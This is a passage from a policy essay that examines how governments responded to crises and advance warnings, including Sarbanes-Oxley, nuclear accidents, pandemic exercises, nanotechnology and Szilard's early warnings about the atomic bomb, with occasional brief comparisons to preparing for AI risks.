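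Romano collected sixteen studies of audit committees. Ten did not find that fully independent committees improved either profits or the honesty of the accounts, one gave inconsistent results, and she considered three of the five favourable ones unreliable. She drew a similar conclusion from most of the research on auditors' other services. She argued that Congress could have known all this when it wrote the law, and either missed or ignored it.

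That claim is weaker than it looks, because seven of the sixteen studies are dated 2003 or 2004, after the act became law, although drafts of some may have circulated earlier. The three favourable studies that Romano rejects had all appeared by 2000. A congressional aide who searched the literature in the summer of 2002 would therefore have found the evidence more evenly divided than Romano did three years later. Research on auditors' other services was also very new, because companies did not have to disclose what they paid for those services until February 2001.

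Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was unevenly drafted and skipped the usual scrutiny, but he thinks it improved how companies are run. He attributes the ferocity of the attacks on it to a belief among law professors that competition between states produces the best company law. He wrote that nobody yet had conclusive data on whether the costs of some provisions exceeded their benefits. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also questioned the "received wisdom" that the act was a mistake. Romano leaves aside other parts of the law, including a new public board to oversee auditors, so the act as a whole could be worth having even if she is right about all four provisions.

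Few of the ideas in the act were new. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, had spent years trying to stop auditors from selling other services to their clients, and settled for a partial ban in November 2000. After Enron, reformers presented this and other stalled proposals as responses to the scandal, much as supporters of surveillance did after September 11. The SEC, an agency full of experts, had therefore promoted one of the measures that Romano considers a blunder. In-house experts may help a government respond quickly, but they can have their own agendas. Romano proposes requiring Congress to review any emergency law periodically, which would also weaken the regulatory ratchet.

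### Crises that changed little

Sarbanes-Oxley became a standard example because so many people thought it had gone wrong, so it is a poor guide to the usual result of a crisis. *Policy Shock* (2017) presents ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in rich democracies. Governments responded to crises in very different ways. Some made cosmetic changes to hide that they were doing nothing. Others gave companies stronger incentives, demanded more openness, reorganised their own agencies or tightened standards.

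The United States responded differently to two large oil spills. Seventeen months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, it enacted a law that made companies pay more for spills and phased out single-hulled tankers. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing eleven workers, the government broke up the agency that had both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, but Congress passed no comparable law on drilling safety. Financial crises more often lead to legislation, though lawmakers sometimes weaken it later. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, in response to the crisis of 2007–08, and relaxed some of its rules for banks in 2018.

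*Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), does not claim that crises usually change regulation. The book's editors wanted to study how regulation changes after a crisis, so they chose cases in which some change had typically followed. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in regulation. They also note that Congress adopted the 1990 acid rain programme without any crisis. They quote an earlier complaint that people believe so firmly in crisis-driven regulation that the idea "remains virtually unexamined" in research.

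A book that selects its cases this way can't provide a value for *q1*. If sixty of a hundred crises led to no new policy, twenty to a reasonable one and twenty to an excessive one, a researcher who studied only the forty new policies would find overreaction half the time, when the true rate is one in five. Some of the sixty governments that did nothing may have been right, and others will have under-reacted.

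*Policy Shock* proposes that governments set up permanent investigative agencies, staffed by experts, to establish the causes of a crisis and shape the recommendations. Governments would have this capacity even if nobody had predicted the disaster, just as air-accident investigators don't need to know beforehand which part of an aircraft will fail.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear power allows a closer comparison because several countries used similar technology and heard about the same accidents. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released a small amount of radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission temporarily stopped granting operating licences, then ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans. The industry founded its own body to inspect plants.

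Hoffman and Durlak compiled figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency and found that reactor closures worldwide did not increase after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But construction starts fell from as many as 35 to 40 reactors a year before the accident to no more than five by the mid-1990s. Hoffman and Durlak doubt that the timing is entirely a coincidence. However, American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Stricter rules after the accident delayed the reactors then under construction and made them more expensive, but it is hard to separate this effect from the rise in costs already under way.

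The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Operators around the world closed one reactor that year and 28 over the next four years. Some of these closures also had other causes. East Germany's Soviet-designed reactors, for example, shut down as the country was being absorbed into West Germany. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. In France, the share of electricity from nuclear power rose from 65 to 75 per cent between 1985 and 1990. It also rose in the United States, Germany and Japan.

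West Germany set up its first environment ministry after Chernobyl. But the historian Karena Kalmbach told Clean Energy Wire that the country's nuclear industry would have had no future even without the accident (*Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance*). Uekoetter (2012) similarly dates the start of the industry's decline to before Chernobyl, more than three decades before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

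### Five countries after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 45 minutes later a tsunami flooded the backup generators in the basements, and three reactors melted down. The waves were about 15 metres high, and the plant could withstand only 5.7 metres. Experts had been warning of waves much larger than that for well over a decade, but Japan's regulators and the plant's owner had under-reacted.

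Hoffman and Durlak's figures show how far nuclear power's share of electricity changed in four countries:

| Country | 2010 | 2013 | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.6% | 19.4% | Safety checks and extra equipment |
| France | 74.1% | 73.3% | Stronger protection for emergency systems |
| Germany | 22.6% | 15.5% | Eight reactors closed immediately, the rest by a deadline |
| Japan | 29.3% | 1.7% | Almost all reactors idle, new regulator |

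After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected every American plant and set up a task force, which made twelve recommendations. The commission then required better protection against extreme events, stronger vents to prevent explosions, and instruments to monitor pools of used fuel. The industry devised its own programme of emergency equipment before the commission had written guidelines for one. Hoffman and Durlak found no sign that the government considered using less nuclear power. They criticise American officials for treating Fukushima as a freak natural event, since the task force had found patchy emergency plans and outdated assumptions about floods and earthquakes in the United States.

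France responded similarly, ordering its plants to build a "hardened safety core" around vital systems. In 2015 its parliament voted to cut nuclear power to half of the electricity supply by 2025, but supporters presented this as a way to diversify the supply, and France later dropped the target.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the British government asked its chief nuclear inspector for a technical review. He found no reason to shut anything down and recommended modest improvements. The government carried on with its plans for new reactors (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, *Climate policies after Fukushima*, 2013). Greenpeace called the review a rushed job meant to give the new reactors a green light. In a poll that summer, 36 per cent of people supported building new reactors and 28 per cent opposed it.

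Germany changed course within days. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended operations at eight of the oldest reactors for three months and appointed an ethics commission, which concluded that the country had less dangerous ways to produce electricity. By July parliament had decided to keep the eight closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. (An energy crisis delayed the last three until April 2023.)

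Panic doesn't fully explain Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, because an earlier government had already agreed a phase-out with the industry in 2000 and written it into law in 2002. Merkel's coalition had cancelled that plan only five months before the accident by extending the reactors' lives by eight to fourteen years, when 63 per cent of Germans opposed an extension. Skea and colleagues consider the 2011 laws more or less a return to the old policy. The accident made the phase-out more abrupt at first and persuaded every major party to support it.

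Japan's reactors shut down gradually, without a single decision to close them all. Operators stopped them one by one for inspection, and local opposition kept them from restarting, so only two were running in November 2012. The government had planned to produce half of the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. In September 2012 it announced that it would aim to end nuclear power during the 2030s, though the cabinet never fully approved the plan. The government also took safety regulation away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which was a sensible reform by almost any standard.

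### What the shutdowns cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give the most detailed estimate for Germany in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*. They put the cost to society of closing the reactors at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and concluded that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity.

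Skea and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about 2011. Germany's nuclear output fell by about 32 terawatt-hours that year. Growth in renewable energy made up 60 per cent of this, lower net exports made up the rest, and Germany burned slightly less fossil fuel than the year before. Skea and colleagues compared 2011 with the previous year, while the other account compared it with what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Suppose a country's nuclear output falls by ten units, its wind power grows by ten, and its coal output stays at fifty. Compared with the year before, wind has replaced nuclear power. But if the wind farms would have been built anyway, keeping the reactors would have reduced coal output to forty, so the closure caused ten extra units of coal.

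A policy should be judged against what would have happened without it, but nobody can observe that. Renewables supplied 20 per cent of German electricity in 2011 and 25 per cent in 2012, and part of that growth may have come from the phase-out. If so, Jarvis and colleagues' figure is too high. Their estimate also depends on how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes and on the monetary value of a life. In an earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the range they later published.

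Even so, Jarvis and colleagues argue that politicians would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of nearly 15,000 years, with three famous accidents, or about one every 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, closing ten reactors would prevent one accident every 500 years. If an accident cost €300 billion, the closures would save an average of €0.6 billion a year. They would be worth €3 billion a year only if an accident cost €1.5 trillion.

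Officials in 2011 knew that coal smoke killed people, so this criticism doesn't rely on hindsight. But they could not have known that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 and cut off much of Germany's gas, so it would be unfair to count the resulting harm against their decision. It would also be unfair to blame the accident for all the harm from the phase-out, since the 2002 law would have closed many of the same reactors within a few years. And some Germans objected to nuclear power for reasons the calculation doesn't include, such as dislike of the large, secretive institutions that nuclear power required.

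After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on reactors. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compared how many people died in cold weather as prices rose. It estimated that at least 1,280 more people died between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28 per cent of the population, because higher prices led them to use less heating. An earlier study had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around the plant.

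This estimate leaves out air pollution, which would add to the toll. But the government was also asking people to save electricity, and electricity use in Tokyo fell by 16 per cent in the first summer, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from prices. The toll should be compared with the harm from accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, rather than with the evacuation deaths, which turning off other reactors could not undo. Japan had just discovered that its regulator had overlooked a known danger at one plant, so it had good reason to close others for a few months of checks, but much less reason to leave safe ones idle for years.

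### Why the countries differed

Prior public opposition explains Germany's response better than Japan's. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that grew out of it, and protests against the 2010 extension were under way when the tsunami struck. Japan's movement was weak before 2011, yet Japan stopped far more reactors. Party politics also mattered in Germany, where Merkel's party faced state elections within weeks and didn't want to rule out a future coalition with the Greens. In Britain, the main parties had already accepted new reactors, so no large party gained by opposing them.

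Hoffman and Durlak add that Germany had a renewable-energy industry ready to expand. They also stress its old cultural ties with Japan, which campaigners used to make the disaster feel close to home. Skea and colleagues considered the cultural explanation but set it aside because it played little part in the German debate. The renewable-energy explanation is more convincing. In 1991, 60 per cent of Germans expected nuclear power to be a major source of energy in thirty years' time, but by 2004 only 26 per cent did. When the accident came, Germany had an alternative that voters believed in and a phase-out plan it had used before. This pre-positioned policy made its response faster and more drastic.

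The evidence on regulators supports early engagement less than its advocates might hope. Skea and colleagues rate nuclear regulators in both Germany and Britain as highly independent, yet the two countries responded in opposite ways. The researchers do think Britain's quick, independent review helped keep public opinion from turning against nuclear power. But a complacent regulator would also have reassured people, so public calm, though good evidence of trust in a regulator, is poor evidence that the regulator is right.

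Greater knowledge of the risk didn't reliably lead to a milder response either. German politicians and voters had argued about reactor safety for decades. In 2012 the Japanese government held a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people give their opinions, study and discuss the subject for a weekend, and then give their opinions again. Support for giving up nuclear power by 2030, the most drastic option, grew as the participants learned more about energy. They met little more than a year after a meltdown, so the result might have been different in a calmer time. Still, it doesn't support the assumption behind early engagement that people who understand a risk respond in proportion to it.

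None of these explanations is secure, because there are so few countries to test them on. Skea and colleagues compare three countries on ten factors and describe the ratings as their own subjective view. A factor that is unrelated to a country's response and equally likely to be present or absent still has a one in four chance of separating the same country from the other two as the response does. With ten such factors, we should expect two or three to look like explanations by chance. The countries also influenced one another. After Germany chose its phase-out, two German companies withdrew from a project to build reactors in Britain, and the Japanese company Hitachi bought their share.

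Whether a government seems to have overreacted also depends on when someone judges it. According to Meissner, Fukushima triggered phase-outs in South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland as well as Germany, but South Korea abandoned its phase-out in 2022. Skea and colleagues, writing in late 2012, thought the changes in Japan might be historic. That December the Liberal Democratic Party, which supported nuclear power, won a landslide. Kim (2013), writing soon after that election, asked why such an unprecedented shock had failed to change Japan's nuclear policy. Reactors began to restart under the new safety regulator in August 2015.

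## Does advance warning change what officials later do?

Early engagement makes overreaction less likely only if a warning changes how officials behave later. Nobody has tested directly whether warnings lead to measured responses, because researchers can't randomly choose which governments to warn and then wait for a disaster. They have tested whether information changes officials' opinions and policies. There is also evidence from Covid-19, which reached several countries within a few years of their governments rehearsing for a pandemic.

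### Experiments that give officials information

The most informative experiment took place in Brazil, where directly elected mayors have real power over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about sending taxpayers reminder letters. A local instructor described trials in which such letters had persuaded more people to pay, and handed out a short written summary. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

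About 32 per cent of the municipalities in the uninvited group used reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points. Tax officials in the treated municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests the information had spread from the mayors to their staff.

Attending raised the use of reminders by an estimated 10 points, a large effect for a 45-minute talk, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came. An invitation therefore raised it by about 4 points (0.38 × 10), which is the more useful figure for anyone planning briefings for busy officials. The estimate for attending is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Some mayors may also have acted because the talk gave them the idea of sending letters, regardless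 of what the trials showed.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to guess how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then showed some of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own guess towards the study's result, though about a quarter of them didn't move at all. They gave larger studies too little extra weight. One study in Colombia had about eleven times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so a simple statistical model would give it about eleven times the weight relative to the officials' own opinions. The officials gave it less than twice the weight. Officials who find it hard to tell strong evidence from weak will struggle with AI, where the evidence ranges from contrived laboratory tests to real break-ins.

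Legislators respond to researchers too. In a experiment published in 2021, Max Crowley, who studies prevention policy at Pennsylvania State University, and his colleagues put a random group of congressional offices in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices came to value research more as a way of understanding the issues, and cited it more in the bills they introduced. The experiment did not show that the bills were better, or that more of them became law.

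A tax reminder is close to the easiest policy a researcher could ask an official to adopt. It is cheap, offends almost nobody and had worked in several trials, and the mayors already wanted more revenue. Hjort and colleagues chose it partly for these reasons, and they say harder and more expensive policies still need testing. Someone who briefs a minister about AI escaping human control has no trials to describe and no agreed remedy to offer, and most of the possible measures would annoy a powerful industry. The mayor can also check within a year whether more people have paid, while a minister who funds a laboratory to test AI models may never find out whether it prevented anything.

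A warning about a catastrophe is more urgent than advice about tax letters, so it might influence some officials more. But these experiments took place in ordinary times, so none of them measured how informed officials behaved in an emergency.

### Why preparation wins few votes

Even a convinced official has to justify spending money on something that hasn't happened. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness before one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage.

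The $15 figure comes from disasters that happen often enough for researchers to measure the damage, so we can't use it to estimate how much preparing for an AI disaster would save. The weak incentive to prepare probably carries over to AI, because voters are even less likely to notice that an AI accident was prevented.

Some public opposition to preparedness spending may be curable. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which people opposed such spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about it, not because they had never lived through a disaster. If so, people who want governments to prepare should talk to voters as well as officials, because a briefing has to compete with pressure from voters. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random group of New Mexico's state legislators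 the results of a poll of their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

### Britain's rehearsal for a pandemic

In October 2016 Britain spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) records that more than 950 people took part, from the health service, the Department of Health and a dozen other government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and local emergency planners. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined outbreak that would infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Participants held four mock meetings of COBR, the committee that runs the government's emergency response.

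The organisers concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals, care homes and mortuaries could not expand quickly enough and that organisations had made their plans without consulting one another.

In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the UK faced. The committee agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. But according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus. The board set up the next month to carry out the committee's decisions left all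 three ideas out of its plan.

The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government accepted every recommendation and took forward actions on all 22, which could be true if work on the 14 had started but not finished.

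The warning had alarmed ministers in 2017, but Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found it reassuring to learn of the exercise and the board. A structure with resources seemed to mean that "essentially everything was in hand". The board's plan resembled the "fantasy documents" that Lee Clarke studied, which also gave reassurance.

The inquiry blamed competition for staff and money, growing bureaucracy, rapid turnover of ministers and officials, and secrecy. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the report on Cygnus only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The inquiry doubted that the Brexit work was the whole explanation, since the programme was already behind schedule. Some of that work helped. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, said it had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic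 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to other duties. General state capacity can therefore be useful in a crisis it wasn't intended for.

### A ready law and an unready government

Officials did finish a draft emergency bill after Cygnus. Public Health England had recommended considering changes to the law that would make it easier to respond to a severe pandemic. In March 2020 Parliament used the draft as the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which it passed in six days. Preparing the bill in advance at least saved time, as advocates of this approach would expect.

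Ministers ordered the English lockdown under a 1984 public health law, and nobody had worked out beforehand how it would affect the country. None of Britain's exercises had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. In April 2022 a group of officials called the lack of any full assessment of such measures a "significant gap", given that the lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had risked having to create policy during the emergency.

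People still dispute whether the lockdown was an overreaction. In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry described the government's response as too little, too late. It relied on modelling that suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. It also thought a mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had brought in milder restrictions sooner.

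If that is right, the government under-reacted in early March and then had to use a much harsher measure than it might otherwise have needed. A government that can't find infected people to isolate them has to choose between confining almost everyone and letting the disease spread. This supports the argument for state capacity, because better preparation might have prevented both the delay and some of the harm from the lockdown. It also suggests that people who fear under-reaction and people who fear overreaction should sometimes want the same preparations.

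The inquiry was confident that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. This is a reasonable judgement, but nobody can verify it. Cygnus was a rehearsal for influenza, and its scenario began when the disease was already widespread, so participants never practised stopping an outbreak early. A government that acted on all 22 lessons would have had more beds and better plans for care homes, but it might still have been unable to test thousands of people a day.

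### Crimson Contagion

The United States held a larger exercise just before Covid-19. From 13 to 16 August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many local health departments and companies practised responding to a new strain of bird flu. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the imagined virus came from China and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill.

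The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the federal health department (HHS), describes what went wrong in a simulated influenza pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It also lacked money, and would have needed more than $10 billion immediately to secure vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or drugs, and would have been unable to import them once other countries wanted them too. States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion. Many of these problems recurred within months, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

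HHS dated its report on Crimson Contagion January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that they had been unable to address the findings because they were busy with the pandemic (*Biodefense*, 2021). Even a well-run department could not have built mask factories between August 2019 and January 2020, so Crimson Contagion is a poor test of whether officials act on warnings.

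US officials had ten years to fix problems that exercises for biological emergencies kept revealing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which at least two federal agencies practised for such an emergency. It then examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from that period and found 155 weaknesses that involved more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or sharing information, and these problems recurred throughout the decade. GAO did not choose the 19 reports to be representative, and it did not check whether agencies had corrected each weakness.

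The scenarios also show how hard it is to prepare for the right danger. Of the 71 exercises whose subject GAO knew, 24 involved deliberate attacks, 22 involved natural influenza, and only 13 involved any other natural disease that threatened mainly people. Planning for influenza was still of some use. In March 2020 the government adapted a 2018 pandemic plan, adding a White House task force and a clearer structure. A 2022 report by the Democratic majority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee says that experts had warned of faulty planning for decades. It also blames the Trump administration for not treating the virus as seriously as it deserved. More exercises would have done little to fix that second problem.

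### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. The virus spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people, and the public was furious that the government had at first refused to name the affected hospitals.

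South Korea's National Assembly changed the infectious disease law that year to let health officials trace patients' contacts using phone locations and card payments, and to require officials to tell the public where patients had been. The government also created an emergency approval procedure for new diagnostic tests. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the country built up spare hospital beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020 and approved its first commercial test about two weeks later.

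South Korea closed schools and restricted gatherings but never ordered the whole country to stay at home. By the end of 2020 about 900 people there had died of Covid-19, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is only about 30 per cent larger.

In February 2016 British officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS in England. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak and discussed isolating people in hotels. The exercise produced twelve actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and the two about South Korea and quarantine remained unfinished. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of how Asian countries responded might have let it start building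 testing systems earlier.

South Korea changed its laws after living through MERS, while the other government discussed MERS in a meeting and changed very little. This somewhat weakens the case for early engagement, because South Korea learned from a disaster, not from advance warning. It fits better with the hope that a warning shot will prompt governments to prepare. Taiwan, which responded quickly to Covid-19, had also been through an outbreak of another coronavirus, SARS, in 2003.

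The comparison has limits. South Korea's only land border is closed, which made it easier to control who entered, and many South Koreans were already used to wearing masks. Lawmakers also passed the 2015 reforms after a crisis, and the reforms turned out fairly well, though not entirely. In early 2020 officials published patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. The country's human rights commission objected in March, and the health authorities then told local governments to publish less.

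### Did the best-prepared countries do best?

A comparison of many countries should be more reliable than a comparison of two. In October 2019, the think tank Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, compiled with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

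The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, but both suffered very high death tolls from Covid-19. In 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues concluded that the index had not predicted how well the rich countries of the OECD responded. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* adjusted for factors such as age and geography, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the proportion of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted the government and one another.

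Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2023. They pointed out that richer countries usually have older populations and count deaths more completely. If two countries lose the same share of their people, but one records nine in ten deaths and the other only three in ten, the first will seem to have done three times as badly. The researchers therefore used estimates of all deaths above the normal level and adjusted them for age. Countries with higher scores then tended to have fewer deaths, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested.

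The later study uses a better measure of deaths, so the early claim that preparedness made no difference was probably too strong. But countries with high scores also tend to have more wealth and good hospitals, which would save lives even without pandemic planning. A country can also earn points for laws, laboratories and written plans that its leaders then fail to use. None of these studies measured whether a country's restrictions did more good than harm, so a government that kept deaths low by closing everything for two years would have looked successful.

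### Nanotechnology and the memory of genetically modified crops

Nanotechnology looks like a success for early engagement. It uses materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where substances can behave differently than they do at larger scales. By 2003 scientists and officials feared that it would face the same rejection as genetically modified (GM) crops. GM food had reached British shops in 1996 with little public debate. Within three years supermarkets were removing it, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. Britain held a national debate on the crops in 2003, which many people thought was years too late.

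Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told Congress in April 2003 that nanotechnology could meet the same backlash as GM food, and asked for research into its risks. That December, Congress passed a law that funded a nanotechnology programme and required it to consider ethical and environmental concerns and to consult the public, for example through citizens' panels. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject. Their report in July 2004 found no case for a general ban. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known, and that public discussion start before opinions hardened. In the academies' survey, 29 per cent of people had heard of nanotechnology.

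The government again accepted much of the warning but did only part of the work. It paid for several public discussions but was slower to find out whether the particles were dangerous. In 2007 its own Council for Science and Technology criticised it for funding too little research into their effects on health and the environment. A voluntary scheme for companies to report what they were making ran from 2006 to 2008 and drew only about a dozen submissions.

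Regulation came gradually, mostly through changes to existing rules:

| Place | Measure | In force |
|---|---|---|
| France | Companies must declare the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute | 2013 |
| European Union | Makers of cosmetics must label nanomaterials, and notify regulators of many of them | 2013 |
| United States | Companies must report certain nanomaterials to the Environmental Protection Agency | 2017 |
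| European Union | Specific information requirements for nanomaterials under the general law on chemicals | 2020 |

These are mainly demands for information, similar to the process rules that Casper and colleagues want for AI, and none resembles the six-year halt to GM approvals. It is unclear whether they were strong enough. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos. If the tubes turn out to harm workers in the same way, the response will look like under-reaction, and the calm will have contributed to the harm.

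The one scare came in March 2006, when about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic-Nano. The campaigning organisation ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium on nanotechnology. Two months later Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment announced that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the alarm faded. A competent agency had kept a false alarm from becoming a focusing event, as advocates of state capacity would predict. But Germany had founded the institute in 2002 in response to mad cow disease, so the warnings about nanotechnology don't explain this outcome.

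It is also hard to credit early engagement with the general calm over nanotechnology. Nanotechnology never had a serious crisis, so nobody knows how the warned governments would have behaved in one. It also differed from GM food in ways unrelated to engagement. GM food arrived in Britain the same year the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, when trust in official assurances about food was very low. Shoppers saw little benefit for themselves in crops designed to suit farmers and seed companies. Nanotechnology went into sunscreen, tennis rackets and computer chips, which people chose for their own reasons or never thought about.

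The public discussions were also small. NanoJury UK, one of the best known, involved about twenty people in 2005, and most of the population never heard of it. Reaching more people might not have helped. In an experiment published in 2009, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave some Americans a balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits and told others almost nothing. Those told almost nothing held similar views whatever their politics and values. Among those who read the account, people who favoured free markets and individual choice became more positive, while people who favoured equality and collective action became more worried.

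## Nuclear weapons: what early warnings to governments achieved

A nanotechnology crisis has not happened, but nuclear weapons were built twelve years after a physicist first worried about them. Scientists who foresaw them reached the leaders of Britain and the United States before any bomb existed. Those leaders eventually spent about $2 billion building one, but they listened much less when some of the same scientists asked them to hold back.

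### Szilard's patent and his campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard fled Berlin for London in 1933, after Hitler took power. That September he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hit an atom and released two more neutrons, those two could release four, and about eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which countries fight with atomic bombs, so he saw the military use at once. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

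Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. Barton Bernstein writes in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard meant to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. Alex Wellerstein, a historian at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told the researcher Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thinks Szilard used the patent to make British military experts examine the idea. In his view, Szilard hoped the experts would pay for research, which they didn't do.

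Wellerstein doesn't blame the officials for their lack of interest. In 1934 nobody knew that a uranium atom could split, and no experiment supported Szilard's idea. Szilard imagined a process other than fission and planned to start his search among the wrong elements. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". A government that funded every proposal with so little evidence would have wasted nearly all its money, so the officials' response was reasonable given what they could know.

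In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilard, by then in New York, asked physicists in several countries not to publish anything about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but agreed not to after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and in April 1939 his team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

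Szilard kept some results out of the journals, including Fermi's finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so publishing Fermi's finding might have made no difference either. Grace concluded in a 2015 study for MIRI that Szilard had probably slowed the German project somewhat. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises the study, this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

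### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

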